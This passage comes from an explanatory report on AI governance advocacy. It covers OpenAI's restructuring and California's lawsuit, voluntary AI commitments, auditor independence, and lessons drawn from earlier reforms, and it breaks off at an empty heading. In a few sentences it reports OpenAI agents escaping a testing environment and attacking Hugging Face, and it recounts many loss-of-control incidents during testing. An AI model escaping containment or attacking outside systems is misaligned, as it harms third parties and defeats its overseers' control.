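The nonprofit's power to appoint directors may also be weaker than it sounds. When the deal took effect, the same people sat on both boards, with one exception. If they care mainly about the business, they have no reason to replace themselves. Other shareholders can remove directors with a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. Critics quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* considered the nonprofit's control nominal for reasons like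 these.

The nonprofit also has a financial reason to prefer speed when its safety committee might need to order a delay, because its right to extra shares pays out only if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years.

### Was it the campaign or the officials?

The officials' powers were necessary. OpenAI could have ignored an open letter, but the attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. The company was also short of time, because half of a planned $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI expected to win could have cost it that money by causing a delay.

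Much depended on the officials, as Elon Musk's experience shows. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who was suing the company, had far more money than the coalitions. He asked Bonta for "relator status", which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. Bonta refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), filed in federal court that April.

It's harder to say what the campaign added. Both investigations began before the April letter, so the letter didn't start them. OpenAI's announcement of 5 May came soon after the letter and credited conversations with civic leaders as well as the attorneys general. However, Not For Private Gain's own statement cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was already considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk. The company therefore had a business reason to keep the nonprofit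 in control.

The campaign is most likely to have influenced the details of the conditions. It gave two state offices, neither of which specialises in AI, a legal and technical analysis of what the public stood to lose. Not For Private Gain found that the result addressed "many—though far from all" of the concerns in its May letter. The campaign may have caused this, but the officials' own lawyers and advisers could have noticed the same problems. If the two offices ever released drafts of the conditions from before and after each letter, the drafts would show whether the campaign had changed them.

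In any case, advocates can learn from the coalition's choice of target. The coalition found officials who already had jurisdiction and an open investigation, and whose cooperation the company needed by a certain date.

### The year after the deal

The deal required a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's testing centre. He has the kind of expertise Not For Private Gain had asked for. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the deal's first year, calls the appointment the bare minimum, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

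The safety committee faced a harder test in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have demanded better containment. Not For Private Gain had warned in 2025 that part-time directors couldn't supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff. The agreement entitles the nonprofit to help from the company's employees but doesn't require it to give the committee any of that help, although *OpenAI Report Card* argues that the agreement required the nonprofit to staff the committee properly.

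Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the company. It accuses them of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The case relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not the 2025 agreement. Those laws apply to any business in California, so Bonta could have brought much the same case against a rival with no nonprofit.

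The investigation produced information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, then admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. The complaint also accuses the company of withholding details. OpenAI objected that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

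California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could also count violations in a way that produces a much larger figure. The state is also asking the court to make the company surrender any profits from the conduct and change its practices, and either could cost far more than the fines. The court has not yet ruled.

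The nonprofit has done better on the financial part of the 2025 deal. By December 2026 it had $167 billion and was the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### Do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including testing their models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders try to break its models. A company got a point for each question where something it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done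 what it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed a year after the first companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and would let a thief run it. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it, since describing defences can help an attacker. Others mostly didn't develop their own models, so the commitment hardly suited them.

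The scores therefore measure what companies could show, which may be less than what they did, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The study also doesn't show whether companies acted because of the commitments. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises, adapted to what each company does, and a public report six months later on what each signatory has changed.

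A company that breaks a voluntary promise may still face legal consequences, because consumer protection law doesn't allow it to mislead people about keeping that promise. California's case against OpenAI, for example, is partly based on differences between what the company told the public about its safeguards and what it did.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Before SB 53 the group could only have embarrassed the company, but now it can also report a possible violation to the attorney general.

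### What ratings and reviews have changed

Public ratings make it easier for journalists and officials to see which company is behind the others, but their effect on the companies is hard to isolate. OpenAI disclosed further safety incidents in mid-September 2026, days after the Midas Project's accusation. By then California had also opened its investigation, which gave the company a stronger reason to disclose them. Wang and colleagues' scores cover a single period, so they can't show whether low-scoring companies improved after publication.

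METR, the non-profit that measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, has had better access than most outsiders. In October 2026 it reviewed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

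In November METR added that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate of this speedup, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for accelerated progress. The timing suggests that METR's work influenced the decision, but Anthropic may have reached the same conclusion alone. In the filing, it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

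Without METR's reviews, the public would have had only Anthropic's word that the risk was low, and would not have known that an expert with inside access found the reasoning weak. However, Anthropic chose to allow the reviews, and a company with more to hide could refuse them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a new set of commitments with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers:

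- technical controls on what models can do
- an internal team that monitors the models
- independent outside audits
- oversight by the company's board

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties, and the administration announced no way to enforce it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

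The accord had no dates at first. In early December the companies and the administration agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
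| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These commitments are more specific than many of those from 2023, and anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. But a company can meet that deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies also write the "minimum internal standards" themselves. None of the published deadlines is for a public report, which is the main improvement Wang and colleagues had recommended.

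### Who should choose the auditors?

Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, a problem that financial auditing has faced for decades.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the same firm to help design its safety controls and then audit them. It could also ask for a narrow audit, such as one that covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons, and let customers assume that a favourable result applied to the whole model. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties and the limits of each audit. These gaps are real, although Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms.

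The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), published the day before the accord, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, instead of letting companies choose their own. Developers that joined would pay fees into a common fund. Auditors would then have no reason to fear that reporting bad results would lose them the next contract.

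The proposal has two weaknesses. Joining would be optional, so companies with the most to hide could stay out unless a law or a large customer required them to join. The clearinghouse would also need federal oversight, and the federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left agencies more exposed to partisan influence. After what happened to CAISSI in 2026, companies and the public might doubt that assignments would stay neutral.

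Some of the benefit doesn't require a new body. The six companies could publish each auditor's name, fee, and other work for the company, along with the questions the auditor is allowed to investigate. Advocates could ask for this before the January board meetings, and a company that refused would have to explain why it wouldn't do what its competitors had agreed to do.

### The case for voluntary action

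Voluntary measures can begin sooner than laws. The accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing, while the EU waited two years before it could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Companies can also try different methods, drop the ones that fail, and adopt the same practice in every country where they operate. Wang and colleagues add that a company not worried about legal liability can concentrate on what works instead of what its lawyers can defend.

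Companies also know their own systems best, an argument Trump used for self-policing when he told reporters that frontier models are "very complex" and hard for outsiders to examine. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the accord was a start and that the companies would do more. SB 53 gives this some support, since it made an existing voluntary practice compulsory.

But a company is better informed only if it checks what its AI systems are doing. OpenAI had more access to its own agents than anyone else, yet it learned about the attack from Hugging Face. Critics such as Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center also argue that the race between companies leads to unsafe decisions, and that only liability and regulation can change this.

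Speed is the better argument, particularly for measures that are inexpensive and hard to fake, such as a named auditor or a public list of incidents. The argument is much weaker for expensive measures. A company choosing between delaying a valuable model and breaking a promise that carries no penalty has a strong financial reason to break the promise, unless its customers, employees or a court can make breaking it more expensive than the delay.

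## Which lessons from earlier reforms carry over to AI?

The lesson that carries over best is that auditors are more honest when someone other than the company they audit chooses them, pays them and checks their work. Lessons about campaigns against companies and about using existing procedures also apply to AI, but mainly to small changes. There is good evidence that laws last, but it comes from policies that people soon stopped arguing about, and people may keep arguing about AI. The evidence on protest and unusual coalitions is the weakest because it consists of a few famous cases.

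### Prepared proposals and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Policymakers can turn to a new problem within days, but specialists may need years to develop a workable proposal and get used to it, so advocates have to prepare before the window opens.

Kingdon's research on US health and transport policy included 23 case studies and 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's study guide to his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Advocates can use this kind of evidence to understand how a particular proposal succeeded, but not to estimate how often prepared proposals fail. Later research hasn't done much to establish that failure rate. Cairney and Jones (2016), in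 *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, reviewed 41 articles, most of them from an expert's list of good examples, and found that few engaged with the theory in depth.

Larger studies suggest that a crisis by itself changes little. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared natural disasters in 85 countries with the scores that governments gave their own disaster policies between 2007 and 2015. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters did no better than the others. The researchers didn't record whether anyone had a proposal ready, so Kingdon could still be right. But an AI disaster by itself may not produce good AI policy.

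A crisis can also help a reform's opponents. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) found that US state legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions doubled. The paper found no significant effect on laws that tightened them. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of gun control had become better organised. He predicted, in line with Kingdon's argument, that they would be readier to promote specific policies after future shootings.

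Congress had a brief opportunity to act on AI in September 2026, after several cyberattacks and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher. On 10 September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relayed a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window for action before the midterm elections "essentially shut". President Trump's opposition to regulation was one obstacle, according to *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026). *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reports that lawmakers also disagreed about what to do. By late September, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on AI's electricity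 costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

These events fit Kingdon's account, because attention arrived before lawmakers had an agreed proposal or a willing president. Another window may open when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes pending bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches, and cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. The main difficulty for supporters of regulation is now choosing between competing proposals and getting one past a possible veto, rather than winning public attention.

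Opponents of strict rules can use the same window. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the veto threat makes this a good moment for light regulation. A safety group that has drafted only its ideal bill may have nothing to offer when lawmakers look for one the president would sign.

Years of preparation may not always be necessary. Cairney and Jones describe a rival theory from Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, who led the study of 98 lobbying issues. In this theory, policy can change suddenly when an issue reaches a body that isn't committed to the existing approach. AI is new enough that many agencies and committees have no settled approach, so a proposal drafted in a few weeks might sometimes succeed.

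### How long laws last

Once a law passes, it tends to last, even if voters barely approved it. Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* describes a study of more than 800 US state policies that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing in referendums since 1900. A policy that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5%, so the vote itself should explain most of the later difference between the two groups. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed.

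Freitas-Groff chose close votes because they create this natural experiment, not because narrow victories last longer than big ones. Smaller samples of state laws, federal laws and foreign referendums show a similar pattern.

A gap of about 40 percentage points that lasts for a century amounts to about 40 extra years of the policy. Charities that estimate the value of advocacy often assume about five years. One reader objected that charities may choose a short period to allow for other uncertainties, such as benefits that shrink over time. Freitas-Groff accepted that the choice of period is connected to these uncertainties but still thought 50 to 100 years would be a better assumption for most issues.

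The explanation that best fits the data is that policies last because people lose interest after the vote. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds or that policies created their own support. Policies were less likely to last if they affected more people or had attracted more news coverage. A single vote also seemed to matter less for taxes and for bills in Congress, where a weaker version of a failed proposal often passed later. California's SB 53, which followed the veto of a stronger bill, fits this pattern.

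AI laws may not benefit from the same loss of interest. AI has become a bigger political issue, and legislators can easily renegotiate thresholds, penalties and deadlines. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI before they started to apply, and Congress could override California's law at any time.

A law can also stay in force after the technology has made it irrelevant, and Freitas-Groff names AI that transforms society as one possible cause. For example, if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power than SB 53's threshold, the law could survive for decades without covering them.

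Advocates who lose a vote can sometimes recover part of the loss by trying again. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied local referendums on land conservation. Municipalities that narrowly rejected a proposal later held about 0.5 more referendums, and passed about 0.28 more, than those that narrowly approved one.

The parts of an AI law that nobody wants to argue about again, such as whistleblower protections or the deadline for reporting an incident, are probably the most likely to last. Bad provisions can last for the same reason. If Congress overrides state AI laws and the public then loses interest, the states might not get their powers back for a long time.

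### Evidence and existing routines

Government offices often fail to act on good evidence, even when they helped to produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) follows up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities. The Behavioural Insights Team, which advises governments on how people respond to policies, had helped city departments test changes to letters and emails, such as a clearer demand for an unpaid traffic fine. When contacted two to six years later, the departments had adopted a tested message from 27% of the trials.

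The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption, as cities adopted 30% of the messages that clearly worked and 25% of the others. Whether a city was already sending a message that it could edit mattered far more. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 such cases (67%), but in only 6 of 52 cases (12%) where the message was new. Academics and specialists had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

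DellaVigna and colleagues think organisational inertia is the main reason. An existing letter already has a budget and someone who sends it, so changing the words is easy. A new letter stops when the trial ends unless somebody decides to keep sending it. The cities didn't choose at random which trials would use an existing letter, so other differences could explain part of the gap. But the gap was just as large between trials within the same city. City employees said that support from senior decision-makers would help them most, and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful.

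An experiment in Brazil gives more encouraging results on whether evidence changes policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports on 1,818 mayors at a convention, about half of whom were invited to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% were using such letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised it by about four points.

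The mayors' case still has something in common with the American one. Reminder letters are cheap and simple, and Hjort and colleagues don't know whether information would have the same effect on an expensive policy. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session had a larger effect in places that already sent taxpayers some kind of message.

Governments can also adopt much bigger changes if their leaders want to. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study which found that China's government extended 54% of 633 regional policy experiments nationwide. These included carbon trading and farm insurance, which are much harder to introduce than a letter.

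Some organizations involved in AI governance now have routines that advocates can use. NIST revises its security frameworks, developers update their safety frameworks, and California collects incident reports. If a hospital association wants California to learn how often AI incidents affect patients, it could ask the Office of Emergency Services to add a question to its incident report form. Creating a new inspectorate for hospital AI would require staff, money and probably a law.

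Many of the biggest AI safety proposals, such as mandatory government testing before release, have no federal routine to build on. The lesson also assumes that officials are busy or indifferent, and it is less useful when they are hostile. CAISI, for example, already had a routine for publishing its assessments, but the White House stopped it.

### Cage-free eggs and company campaigns

Animal welfare groups have persuaded food companies around the world to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Most companies whose deadlines have passed seem to have kept their promises. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reports figures from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal protection groups. The coalition tracked 1,147 companies with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, and 92% had finished the change by July 2025, up from 89% in the previous year's report.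 By comparison, AI companies could show that they had kept only about half of their 2023 promises to the White House.

The demand suits a public campaign because it concerns one product, has a deadline, and can be checked against a company's purchasing records. Eggs are also a small part of what most restaurants and supermarkets sell, so these businesses can change egg suppliers without changing anything else. However, the figures cover only this demand, so they can't show which of these features mattered most.

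The success rate also makes the campaign look more complete than it is. The Baja Post's *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* (2024) counts nearly 2,600 promises in total, while 1,199 companies had fulfilled theirs. The 89% rate leaves out promises that aren't due yet, and counts a small restaurant chain the same as a huge supermarket. The campaigners also compile the figures themselves. They judged 82% of companies with worldwide promises to be making good progress, according to Foodservice Footprint's *Food businesses crack cage-free challenge*.

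Farms have changed too, but campaigns may not be the only reason. In the United States, the share of laying hens in cage-free housing rose from 10% to 48% in a decade, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026), and 11 states have banned the production or sale of eggs from caged hens. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that such laws could explain some of the companies' promises. The EU's ban on the smallest cages took effect in 2012. A company that expects a ban gives up little by promising what the law will soon require.

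Some demands on AI companies, such as publishing an auditor's name and fee, have the same features. A demand not to release a model until it is safe doesn't, because a delay is expensive and outsiders might disagree about whether the company had complied.

The campaign against eggs from caged hens is a better model for influencing the hospitals, banks and schools that buy AI than for influencing AI developers. Egg campaigners could start with the most willing of more than a thousand companies and use those promises to put pressure on the rest, but there are only a few leading AI developers. A developer that delays a model may also lose its lead, while a supermarket that stops selling eggs from caged hens is unlikely to lose its whole business to a rival. There are many AI buyers, and each could promise to buy only from developers that publish an outside test.

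### Who supervises the auditors?

American accountants largely supervised themselves until 2002. The public lost trust in this system after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had hidden large debts, yet its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Enron also paid Andersen for consulting, so Andersen could lose a lot of business by upsetting its client.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe what it changed in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). A non-profit body now decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricts the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies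 to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't agree.

It is hard to measure how much the act improved company accounts. Congress changed managers' legal duties and companies' internal controls at the same time, and it applied the rules to almost every publicly traded company, so researchers had no good comparison group.

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides clearer evidence, although it concerned pollution. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose half of the plants in each of two regions for a new system:

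- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard. The new system cut false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result. Plants under the new system also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones cut pollution the most.

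Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Rotation and the threat of punishment had not kept them honest, because hardly anyone checked their work.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together in the trial, so they can't tell which ones were necessary. They also warn that the result may not apply to other industries. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that broke the rules, which gave owners a reason to clean up once the auditors started telling the truth.

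The White House accord creates the same conflict of interest, but Gujarat's solution would be harder to apply to AI. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again. With an AI model, two honest teams can reach different results because one worked harder to draw out the model's dangerous abilities. A useful repeat test would need an agreed method and access to the same version of the model.

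The EU is closer to having what it needs because the AI Office can demand access to a model and test it. No US agency has equivalent power over all the leading developers. Technology governance expert Nuala O'Connor told Newsweek that mandatory independent testing might win bipartisan support. Congress could recreate the system that failed in Gujarat if it requires outside tests but nobody repeats any of them.

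### Unusual coalitions and public protest

In 2012 Colorado and Washington became the first US states to legalise recreational cannabis, each with about 55% of the vote. John McKay, a former federal prosecutor, supported Washington's campaign, while some medical cannabis patients opposed it because of its rules on driving. Support from law enforcement made it harder to dismiss the proposal as something only cannabis users wanted.

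In *Campaigns in Emerging Issues*, Andrew Freedman draws on his work coordinating Colorado's cannabis regulation to argue for coalitions of unlikely allies on AI. He now leads Fathom, an AI policy organisation. The comparison between cannabis and AI is hard to test. Gallup found that support for legal cannabis had risen from about a quarter of Americans in the mid-1990s to about half by 2011, so campaigners may have won mainly because voters had already changed their minds.

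Other states show the limits of a broad coalition. In 2015 Ohio's voters rejected cannabis legalisation by almost two to one. The proposal would have reserved commercial growing for ten sites that belonged to the campaign's investors, and even some supporters of legalisation opposed it. Florida's 2024 campaign had money from a large cannabis company and an endorsement from Donald Trump, but it won about 56% of the vote and needed 60%. AI safety groups that work with AI companies risk a result like Ohio's, because voters may turn against a rule that seems to protect its sponsors.

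European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops produced results faster. In the late 1990s, environmental groups campaigned against GM food, activists destroyed crops, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands. In June 1999 five EU governments said they would block new approvals, and the EU approved no new GM crops until 2004. It also introduced stricter labelling, and since 2015 member states have been able to ban growing EU-approved GM crops.

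The protests had several advantages. Shoppers saw little benefit from GM food, supermarkets could buy other ingredients, and a few national governments could hold up a decision for the whole EU. Many Europeans had also lost confidence in food regulators after mad cow disease. In the United States, by contrast, farmers came to plant GM varieties on more than 90% of their soybean land, and California's voters narrowly rejected a labelling law in 2012.

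Protest can also produce a policy that the evidence doesn't support. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU's halt to approvals of GM products broke trade rules by causing undue delay. In 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence that the GM foods on sale were less safe to eat than conventional ones. Advocates who start a public movement can't be sure it will demand the rules they consider most useful.

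Unusual coalitions have already formed around AI, such as the one that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026, and members of Congress have formed a bipartisan AI caucus. But the cannabis campaigners could put their proposal directly to voters. The United States has no national referendums, so an AI coalition that wants a federal law has to get it through Congress.

The conditions that helped the GM protesters are mostly missing for AI. Many people find AI useful, and companies build it into products that customers already depend on. Data centres are a closer match, because neighbours can see them and local officials can often refuse permission. But a company that is refused permission can build elsewhere, and the refusal doesn't change how it tests its models.

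### How well each lesson applies

Confidence in this table means confidence that the lesson will hold for AI. It can be low even when the original research was good.

| Lesson | Condition | Does AI meet it? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared proposals win when a policy window opens | Attention, an agreed proposal and willing leaders coincide | Partly: attention is high, but proposals compete and the president may veto them | Medium |
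| Laws last once they pass | People lose interest, and the technology doesn't make the law obsolete | Partly: likelier for technical provisions than for disputed limits on models | Low to medium |
| Officials adopt evidence that fits existing routines | A routine exists, and leaders don't oppose the change | Partly: yes for forms and guidance, rarely for new powers | Medium |
| Company campaigns work when the demand is narrow, cheap and checkable | Outsiders can verify the change, and it doesn't help a rival much | Yes for disclosure, no for long delays to a model | Medium |
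| Auditors need outside supervision | Someone independent can repeat the tests, and a regulator acts on the results | The conflict of interest is the same; the EU has some of the powers needed, and the US has few | High for the problem, medium for the solution |
| Unusual coalitions and protest can move a new issue | Voters can decide directly, or buyers and governments can refuse the product | Mostly no: coalitions exist, but AI is hard to refuse, except for local data centres | Low |

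## How should an advocate choose where to act?

An advocate can compare targets by estimating how much their work would raise the chance of a change, how much good the change would do each year, and how long the change would last. In the invented example below, this method favours campaigning for a law over joining a standards committee or advising an agency, but small changes to the numbers reverse the result. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding which assumption a choice depends on than for making the choice. The method comes from a 2021 framework whose two worked examples are about Swiss foreign aid and American drug regulation, so nobody has shown that it helps advocates pick good targets in AI policy.

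### Two models for two stages

The Effective Institutions Project offers a specific-strategy model for advocates who already have an institution in mind and a definite plan for changing it. The model has three parts:

- **Opportunity:** how much good the plan would do if it worked, how long the effects would last, and how much the advocate's involvement would raise the chance of success.
- **Risk:** the chance that getting involved would make things worse, for example by crowding out a better attempt in the next five years.
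- **Cost:** what the advocate would spend, including staff time.

The advocate subtracts the risk from the opportunity and divides the result by the cost. The ordinary chance of failure lowers the opportunity rather than adding to the risk, because a plan that fails harmlessly only wastes money. Advocates should also count only what they add. If a campaign already has a 40% chance of success and a new donor would raise it to 42%, the donor adds two percentage points.

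An advocate can use the generic-strategy model to compare many institutions before having a plan for any of them. They first estimate how much depends on an institution's decisions over the next ten years, allowing for the chance of an extreme year, such as one with a nuclear war for the US military. They then score the institution from 0 (its worst plausible performance) to 100 (its best), both as it is now and as it would be after a large, well-designed reform effort. Finally, they subtract the improvement that other reformers would achieve anyway. For example, if 1,000 units of benefit are at stake and reform would raise the score from 50 to 60, the gain is 100 units. If others would achieve half of that, the advocate could add at most 50 units.

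The Effective Institutions Project applied this model to the US Food and Drug Administration. It estimated how much better emergency planning at the agency could reduce existential risk (the risk of an event that permanently ruins humanity's future). It multiplied published estimates of such risks over the next century by guesses about the agency's influence on them, which put the agency's share at between 0.00001 and 0.171 percentage points. The project assumed that reform could remove 60% of that share and that other people would achieve half of the improvement anyway, which left a reduction of at most about 0.05 points.

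The highest estimate of the agency's share is about 17,000 times the lowest. The case study also gives inconsistent figures. A share of 1 in 10,000, which it describes as more plausible, would leave 0.003 points after the same two steps, but its stated likely range is 0.0001 to 0.001. A model this rough can help an advocate distinguish an institution that matters enormously from one that hardly matters, but it can't help them choose between the EU's AI Office and the US government's AI testing centre.

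In its own AI work, the Effective Institutions Project targets several kinds of institution. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* describes attempts to influence technology companies, governments and international bodies, as well as advice to donors about which AI projects to fund. Advising donors is an indirect way of choosing targets, since donors decide which other campaigns have the money to operate.

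### The Zürich aid campaign

In 2016 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a non-profit then based in Switzerland, tried to get the city of Zürich to raise its foreign aid budget from about $3 million to $87 million a year and give the money to projects that had done well in scientific trials. It needed 3,000 signatures to force a binding public vote. When EAF asked donors to pay for the campaign, it estimated a 9% chance of success.

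According to *EAF's ballot initiative doubled Zurich's development aid*, written by one of the campaigners, the city council and influential charities thought the proposed increase in aid was extreme. Zürich's voters tend to follow the council's recommendation, so the campaigners' estimate of the initiative's chance of success soon fell below 1%. The city began drafting a counterproposal, as often happens in Switzerland, but the draft didn't mention effectiveness.

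In June 2018 the campaigner presented EAF's case to the council's finance commission and promised to withdraw the original proposal in return for changes to the city's draft. The revised draft set aid at $5–17 million a year and told the city to base its grants on "the available scientific research on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness". The council supported it by 79 votes to 38, and the campaigner now estimated a 77% chance of success. In November 2019 about 70% of voters approved it. The Effective Institutions Project says the aid budget roughly doubled, but the campaigner's figures show a rise from around $3 million to around $8 million.

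EAF wanted to change how one city made grants, which is an institution-focused aim, but it won through a public ballot. It also needed inside advocacy, because voters were unlikely to pass a proposal that hadn't been negotiated with the council. The council would have had little reason to negotiate without the signatures.

The Effective Institutions Project measured the benefit in WELLBYs, a unit that combines how long people live with how satisfied they are. It estimated that the campaign produced 1,600 WELLBYs for every $100,000 spent, compared with 400 for giving cash to poor people and 4,000 for preventing malaria. These are middle estimates. The campaign's estimates ranged from 40 to 10,000, so it might have been much worse than giving cash or better than most malaria programmes.

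The calculation also multiplies the 9% chance by the benefits of the law that passed, but the 9% was a forecast for an earlier proposal with more than ten times as much money. The campaigner later admitted overestimating the first proposal's chances and underestimating the chances of a good counterproposal. Advocates for AI laws could make the same mistake. Anyone who had estimated only the chance of California passing SB 1047 would have missed the value of the weaker law that followed, so an estimate should include the compromises a campaign might produce.

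EAF had expected the campaign to cost about $100,000, but it cost $220,000, mostly because of the time senior staff spent on it. By the time the law passed, EAF had turned to other work and could do little to check how the city spent the new money.

### A worked comparison for AI

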